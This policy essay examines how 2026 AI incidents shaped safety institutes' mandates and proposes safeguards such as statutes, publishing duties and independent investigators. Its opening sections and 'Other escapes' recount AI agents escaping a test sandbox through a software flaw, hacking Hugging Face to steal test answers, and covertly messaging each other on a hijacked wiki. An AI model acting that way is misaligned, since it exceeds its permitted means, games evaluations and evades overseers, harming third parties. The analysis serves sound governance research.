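From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct connection to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software for them, used it to get online, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Then they broke in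 and took the answers from its database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. Its models were pursuing the goal it had set, but by means it had not allowed, and it could still shut them down. The incident was a real loss of control, though small and temporary.

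Blame fell mostly on the developer, as predicted in the table. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports an inquiry by 15 Republican state attorneys general. Alabama opened its own investigation, according to *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Deccan Chronicle), which adds that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had passed. In a letter to OpenAI, Congressman Casar blamed "improper sandboxing", meaning that the company had not sealed off its test properly.

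People agreed much less about what kind of problem it was. Many treated it as a matter of computer security:

- The leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published.
- SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the lasting lessons were old ones, such as isolating programs that run unknown code and limiting what each account can do.
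- Former officials and security experts warned of similar break-ins at government agencies with old systems, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*.

Others treated the AI system's escape as a reason to loosen some of the restrictions on AI systems, citing competition from China. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) cites this as a sign that overcautious American models could drive customers to Chinese ones.

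OpenAI itself interpreted the incident more as a loss-of-control problem. It wrote that the incident showed a need for better alignment and closer monitoring of internal tests, and it later said it would slow the development of new models.

### One breach, two outcomes

In Britain, the breach probably changed AISI's mandate. About three months later, the government announced that AISI was planning for major incidents involving AI agents. This work directly concerns loss of control, though AISI shares it with the National Cyber Security Centre.

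The American institute gained nothing visible from the breach. Its director resigned in July, just as the breach was becoming public. In late November, NIST still described the institute's focus as "demonstrable risks", without naming loss of control as an example. The breach had arguably made loss of control a demonstrable risk, so staff could have worked on it without a change to that description. The institute's research blog does discuss models that cheat on tests, which is how the breach began, but nobody in government publicly assigned the institute to work on loss of control.

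President Trump asked the industry to police itself. On 29 September, he and the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) doesn't mention a role for the institute. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee it. According to the accord, some of these steps might later become law. A few days later, he announced a Super Intelligence Force with the stated purpose of keeping the United States ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

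The federal process for reviewing new models also does not address the problem. The administration designed it around cyberattacks and finished it in August, after the breach. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the process leaves out models that anyone can download and encourages companies to share other models close to their public release, a stage OpenAI's prototype would never have reached.

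The same incident led to a new task in one country and none in the other, so the outcome does not depend only on the kind of incident. AISI had stable funding and a former director close to the Prime Minister. The American institute had neither, and its government preferred to leave the matter to companies. The table's forecast for loss of control holds only where someone in government wants the institute to do the work.

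### Other escapes in 2026

Anthropic disclosed its first hacking incident soon after OpenAI's breach, and SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* discussed both as lessons for companies' security chiefs. By September, CBS News was describing one of Anthropic's disclosures as "the fourth of its kind". No government seems to have changed an institute's tasks because of Anthropic's incidents alone, but they may have added to the pressure from OpenAI's breach. Britain's October funding was partly a response to incidents at both companies.

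In August, researchers reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test onto the open internet. The American and British institutes had tested it together in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited both findings in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He objected strongly to the American institute's lack of a permanent director, but three of his four questions were about Chinese models, including whether the institute would test them for propaganda. If Lutnick had agreed to everything in the letter, the institute would have had more work, but little of it on loss of control.

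The EU's AI Office did not need a new mandate to receive OpenAI's report that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, because the AI Act already requires developers to report serious incidents. In the spring, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the wiki over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed the report with the European Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

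The episode also exposed two gaps in the rules. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for reporting serious harm, but nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The duty to report also begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, which would exclude the prototype in the Hugging Face breach. The current rules may therefore treat an escape as less serious than an ordinary data theft. The Commission has announced no enforcement and no change to the rules.

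### Flaws in PHP and the November outages

On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks. Programmers and website owners dealt with the problem by installing the fixes, and no institute is known to have gained or lost a task.

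The outages of 11 to 17 November did more visible damage. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that officials and companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. AI was indirectly involved, since organisations were hurrying to repair flaws it had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs. Again, no institute's mandate is known to have changed.

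These two cases fit the forecasts for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures only loosely, because PHP was a near miss and officials did not attribute the outages to AI. They show that even a disruptive event does not fall to an AI institute until someone in authority says that AI caused it. Both cases are recent, so a government could still cite either one in a budget or a bill.

Of all these events, the Hugging Face breach has the clearest link to a changed mandate, and only in Britain. Most of the others led to letters, investigations or repairs. This pattern is close to what Nohrstedt and colleagues found for natural disasters, and suggests that an AI incident will most likely have no effect on an institute.

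### A staffing example

When an incident brings new duties, the effect on an institute's other work depends on how much of the cost the government pays. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, of whom 40 work on cyber, 30 on biological and chemical risk and 30 on loss of control. After a serious cyberattack, ministers give it duties that need 50 more people, but the government pays for only 20. The institute now has 120 staff for work that needs 150.

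| Outcome | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Loss of control | Total | Share for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Ministers fund all 50 posts | 90 | 30 | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| They fund 20, and the other teams give up 15 each | 90 | 15 | 15 | 120 | 12.5% |
| They fund 20 and protect loss of control | 90 | 0 | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| They fund 20 and cut the cyber duty to match | 60 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 25% |

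If the two other teams share the shortfall equally, work on loss of control falls by half, even though the institute grows by a fifth and a minister could truthfully announce its expansion. Unless ministers accepted less cyber work than they had asked for, keeping all 30 posts on loss of control would leave nobody working on biological and chemical risk, which is also catastrophic.

Percentages can mislead here. With full funding, the loss-of-control team's share drops to 20 per cent even though the team has lost nobody. If the biological team disappears, that share is higher, at 25 per cent. Headcounts for each team would show the difference, so the test drawn from FEMA's history uses absolute numbers.

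The loss-of-control team may also lose more people than an equal split implies. A virologist is of little use on a cyber team, but people who study AI agents can usually write code and run tests on computer networks, so managers in a hurry would probably move them first. If all 30 people came from the loss-of-control team, it would have no staff left.

But work on cyber and loss of control overlaps. OpenAI's models got out of their test by hacking, so an institute that measures hacking skills also learns something about whether a model could escape. A researcher who moves to the cyber team may still produce evidence on loss of control. That evidence would not explain why a model tries to escape or how to keep it from trying, and research on those questions would lose staff first.

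### Would any serious incident help?

Many people expect a serious incident to raise concern about every AI risk at once. Voters may not distinguish between hackers who use AI and an AI system that hacks on its own, and a finance minister worried about either can increase an institute's whole budget. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis could weaken the opponents of AI governance in general, whether it began in finance, in war or with a loss of control. If this is right, the size of an incident matters much more than its type.

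The events of 2026 give this view some support. As reports of rogue agents mounted, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for time to let safety measures catch up, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Britain's October funding is better evidence because it involved money. The summer's well-known incidents involved hacking and escapes, yet the government also paid for a biosecurity laboratory.

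Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, played down the same reports, and Trump promised never to hold the technology back. Public anxiety about AI was rising in the United States, but the institute that might have benefited got no new task or permanent director. Similarly, concern about emergencies of all kinds rose after the attacks of 2001, but FEMA's teams for the worst disasters shrank.

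The two views imply different changes in staffing. If concern spreads, an institute's teams for biological risk and loss of control should grow by more than already planned after a large cyberattack. If attention is limited and money is short, those teams should shrink while the institute as a whole grows. Researchers could distinguish the two by tracking each team's headcount and number of tests from a year before an incident to two years after it. They would need several incidents of different kinds, since any one can coincide with a change of government, as happened in Britain in July 2026. They would also need to compare institutes in countries where the incidents drew little attention. AISI could supply the first useful figures by publishing how many posts in each research area the extra £120 million pays for.

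## Rules that could protect a mandate before an incident

Staffing figures would reveal a redirection only after it had begun. Governments can also make redirection harder before an incident occurs. Most of the possible safeguards have been used in other fields, though no AI safety institute has yet relied on one in a serious crisis.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Where governments have tried it | Record |
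|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Ministers can change an institute's work in days | FEMA since 2006 | Mixed |
| Protected budget | New duties take staff from other dangers | American disaster grants since 2018 | Short and disputed |
| Duty to publish | Officials withhold findings | US inspectors general, Britain's intelligence committee | Mixed |
| Separating promotion from oversight | Those who promote an industry also judge its safety | Nuclear power in the United States and Japan | Fairly good but incomplete |
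| Independent investigator | Companies and agencies judge their own mistakes | American transport accidents since 1967 | Good |
| Emergency powers that expire | Temporary powers become permanent | Britain and the United States | Depends on who can renew them |
| Agreements drafted in advance | Attention fades before negotiators finish | Nuclear accidents, greenhouse gases | Good for speed |
| Crisis duties for institutes | Decision-makers ignore the experts | AISI has begun planning for some incidents | Mostly argument |

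### A basis in statute

The American bill closest to becoming law is the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would keep the institute in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

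Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version drafted for the vote, the institute's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would solve one problem from that summer, when officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models without giving the institute much of a say.

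The bill would leave other problems unsolved. The Commerce Department would appoint the director, and the bill doesn't limit when it could dismiss him. The institute would have no right to access models and no regulatory powers. Nobody would have to follow its advice or even reply to it. Transformer expects a statute to protect the institute from a hostile administration and help it attract staff, but a government could keep such an institute open and still ignore it.

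The bill names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not loss of control. But it would require the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress every year on security-relevant abilities that AI systems might "plausibly possess in the upcoming years". This would give staff a better reason to study future dangers than the institute's present focus on "demonstrable risks" does.

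The bill authorises $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule on spending ceilings prevented the increase. The bill would also let the institute hire no more than 15 experts under special pay rules, and its provisions would expire after five years.

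Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had drafted a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for three years. The institute could also charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors and spend that money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it.

The draft mentions loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers would have 15 days to report a loss of control. But the draft also gives the institute 27 duties, including work on detecting AI-generated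 content and a list of occupations that need more training. With so many duties, the institute could neglect catastrophic risk without breaking the law.

By July, according to Transformer, a clause overriding state AI laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one of these parts, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require audits and transparency reports from developers. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill never mentions the institute. The bill gives the institute's proposed responsibilities to a new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. Congress could therefore pass an AI oversight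 law that weakened the institute.

In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, three House members published an outline for new AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

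The law that Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina goes further than any of these bills and is the closest precedent for a legal ban on redirection. It returned FEMA's preparedness work and forbids the Secretary of Homeland Security to substantially reduce the agency's functions or capability, or to divert its assets to other parts of the department, without a new Act of Congress. The law did not stop the administration from openly considering abolishing FEMA in 2025, but a Secretary can no longer take away the agency's work with a memo, as Ridge did in 2004.

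### Money for dangers that have not yet caused harm

A statute that lists several risks does not determine how many people work on each. As the staffing example showed, an institute can grow while its work on loss of control falls by half. Legislators could prevent this by reserving part of the budget, or a minimum number of posts, for dangers that have not yet caused harm. A minimum number is safer than a percentage, which protects very little if the whole budget shrinks.

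AI policy could borrow from American disaster policy, which increases spending on prevention after a disaster. In 2018 Congress let FEMA set aside an amount equal to 6 per cent of certain disaster grants to reduce damage from future disasters. A similar rule for AI would add £6 million for research on future dangers for every £100 million a government spent responding to incidents. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it would end its main programme under this law. A group of states sued, and that December a federal judge ruled that ending it was unlawful. The law gave the programme's defenders a legal basis for their challenge, but the ruling came after months of disruption.

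Britain's legal target for foreign aid has not protected the aid budget from cuts after shocks. The 2015 law commits the government to spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the pandemic, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent to pay for defence.

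Protected money has drawbacks even when the protection works. Managers cannot move specialists to an emergency that needs them, and they may relabel ordinary work to meet the requirement. An institute could, for example, count most cyber testing as research on loss of control, because the two overlap.

### A duty to publish, with a route for secrets

The halt on the American institute's reports in 2026 showed how easily officials can stop a body from publishing when it has no duty to publish. The House bill would not have prevented the halt, because under it the director "may" publish evaluations and could disclose a developer's information only with the developer's consent. The broader draft would require periodic summaries of audit findings, but the director could remove whatever he thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety, and nobody outside the institute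 would check his decision.

US inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies, report to the head of their agency twice a year, and the head must send the report to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but not change the report. British law sets no such deadline for reports by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which must leave out material that the Prime Minister considers harmful to security work. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, shortly before an election, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

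An AI institute could combine the better parts of these arrangements. It would publish every evaluation within a fixed time unless a named official gave a written reason to withhold it. A few legislators with security clearance would receive any withheld finding in full, and the public would learn that it existed and who had withheld it. This would not prevent every abuse, but it would leave evidence for anyone applying the test of capture.

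The main drawback of a duty to publish would be that developers who share models voluntarily might share less. The duty would therefore work best together with a legal right to test.

### Separating promotion from oversight

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civil nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics, including some of its own staff, argued that it neglected safety research and played down problems with emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing and inspection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research, development and weapons programmes to a separate energy agency.

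The reform came more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so a government can separate promotion from oversight before a nuclear disaster. But the 1973 oil crisis helped bring the reform about, because it made the White House want a single agency for energy research. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Separation also gave the regulator little protection from President Trump, who dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025 after ordering it to license reactors faster.

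Both leading AI institutes still have close ties to organizations that promote AI. AISI's new department also spreads AI through the civil service. The American institute has to defend American companies against foreign rules, and it is part of a department whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would not be neutral either. The House bill only lets the Commerce Secretary study a move within his own department.

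A more limited separation would stop developers from choosing their own testers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be open to political pressure.

### An independent investigator of accidents

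After the Hugging Face breach, much of what the public learned about the cause came from OpenAI, whose test had gone wrong. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident, rather than the airline or aircraft maker. The NTSB opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because its investigations might find fault with that department.

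The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence, but it cannot fine anyone, write rules or ground an aircraft. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations. The Transportation Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. No one can use the NTSB's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies somewhat more willing to cooperate. The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. It also criticises other parts of government, as it did the Federal Aviation Administration over the 737 MAX panel failure.

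Such a board for AI could take over investigations that might otherwise occupy an institute's researchers for months. It would need the right to see a developer's logs and internal messages and to interview staff. It would also have to cover near misses, since many AI escapes have caused little measurable harm. The duty to reply would also help an institute, because ministers who rejected its advice would have to say why.

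Hiring staff would be the greatest difficulty. Few people can reconstruct what thousands of AI agents did, and a new board would compete with the institutes for those people. The NTSB lets manufacturers help establish the facts because they know their products best, and an AI investigator would probably depend on developers even more.

### Emergency powers that expire

When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used export controls, which were designed for another purpose. The controls had no published trigger and ended when officials chose. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments write such powers in advance. Predefined conditions would activate the powers automatically, and officials could then demand data or temporarily restrict a system, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. In July Congressman Ted Lieu proposed a narrower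 power that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Emergency powers tend to persist. Expiry dates are meant to counter this, and they work best when the people using a power cannot renew it alone. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. The British government did not use that Act during COVID-19, but it gave its new Coronavirus Act a two-year limit, and most of the temporary powers ended on time or earlier. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades.

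Triggers are harder to write than expiry dates. A trigger that depends on deaths or damage would come too late if a test had already revealed a dangerous ability, while a vague trigger would leave the decision to whoever held office. A clear trigger might be that a model had operated outside its developer's control for longer than a set time.

Putting an expiry date on an institute itself can also harm it. The five-year limit in the House bill and the three-year limit in the broader draft would force Congress to act again, perhaps after memories of Mythos had faded and developers had become better organised. A compulsory review would let Congress correct mistakes without this risk.

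### Agreements drafted in advance

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how a ready text can help governments reach agreement when the politics change. Several countries, including Micronesia and the United States, had been proposing since 2009 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments held informal talks alongside the official ones, which let them explore positions without commitment. When the politics changed, they still had to settle the timetable and the funding, but they already knew the basic design.

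Wilkinson and colleagues think a draft needs three features if governments are to use it in a crisis: agreement on its main obligations, parts that negotiators can adapt to the event, and existing ways of enforcing it. When countries negotiated the Kigali Amendment, the Montreal Protocol already had trade restrictions on non-members and a fund to help poorer countries comply. An AI agreement would have neither. The Kigali Amendment also did not follow a disaster, so the nuclear conventions of 1986 are better evidence that a draft can speed up an agreement after a shock.

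Drafts take little more than officials' time to prepare, though they can go out of date as the technology changes. The bills in Congress also serve as drafts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that if "some scary thing happens" there might be sudden interest in strengthening the institute. Members would then probably start from one of the existing bills, so the bills' details matter now, even if they have no immediate chance of passing.

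### Giving institutes a role in crises

Wilkinson and colleagues want institutes to have formal duties in crisis response "alongside research functions". They propose placing staff close to political leaders, building stronger ties with industry and letting the network of institutes host international teams of experts for emergencies. They argue that the institutes already have technical knowledge and access to developers that other public bodies lack. Formal crisis duties would address the American institute's exclusion from the decisions of June 2026.

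It could also turn an institute into an emergency service. The paper would require governments to pay for the new duties, but it sets no minimum for research and does not require separate response staff. If the money fell short, managers would have to choose between an incident in the news and research that might not produce results for years. Even WHO's emergency programme, which had its own budget, ran short of money.

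The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* does more to protect research. Written when the American institute received $10 million a year, it proposes a centre that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility. Even the lower running cost is more than three times what the House bill would authorise. Evaluation, emergency response and research would each have its own directorate. The director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, and could call emergency meetings of the Council's senior committees.

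The memo assigns 40 to 60 per cent of the staff to technical research, which includes both alignment and evaluations, so the centre could meet the target while its staff did little except test new models. The memo sets aside no share of the staff for emergency response, although emergency response would have its own directorate, so responders would have to come from the other teams. The memo does suggest building up evaluation before full emergency capacity. An independent review after three years could catch a decline in research if the reviewers counted staff by subject.

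Neither proposal has been tested in a serious incident, and the case for both rests mainly on argument. FEMA's history suggests that separate directorates would not be enough if experienced staff and money for exercises disappeared. A safer design would give the response team its own posts and a reserve fund, draw extra experts from a list of outside volunteers, and limit how long managers could borrow researchers. Some borrowing would be useful because people who study loss of control could learn a lot from a real escape.

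### The case for leaving mandates flexible

A law written in 2026 might protect the wrong work, because the most serious danger of 2030 may be missing from today's lists. In 2023, few people would have listed AI agents taking over a disused wiki among the problems an institute should prepare for. The Great American AI Act draft already has this weakness. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and fixed limits like this are the most prone to drift. The House bill handles this better because it would have the institute and several other agencies define the systems it covers by their characteristics and abilities, and update the definition when necessary.

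Independence also weakens democratic control. Voters can remove a minister who neglects fraud or child safety, but not a director whose budget and priorities the law protects. Officials who believe they are preventing a catastrophe may be especially reluctant to accept that the public has other priorities. This objection is strongest against protected budgets, which take a choice away from elected politicians. It is much weaker against a duty to publish or an independent investigator, which give voters more information without changing who makes the decisions.

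A government can keep the power to override an institution while limiting its casual use, as the UK does with the Bank of England. The Bank has set interest rates since the late 1990s, but the Treasury can give it instructions by order in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must put the order before Parliament, and it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. Under a similar rule for AI institutes, a minister could still move staff away from work on catastrophic risk after an incident, but would have to publish an order and defend it in Parliament.
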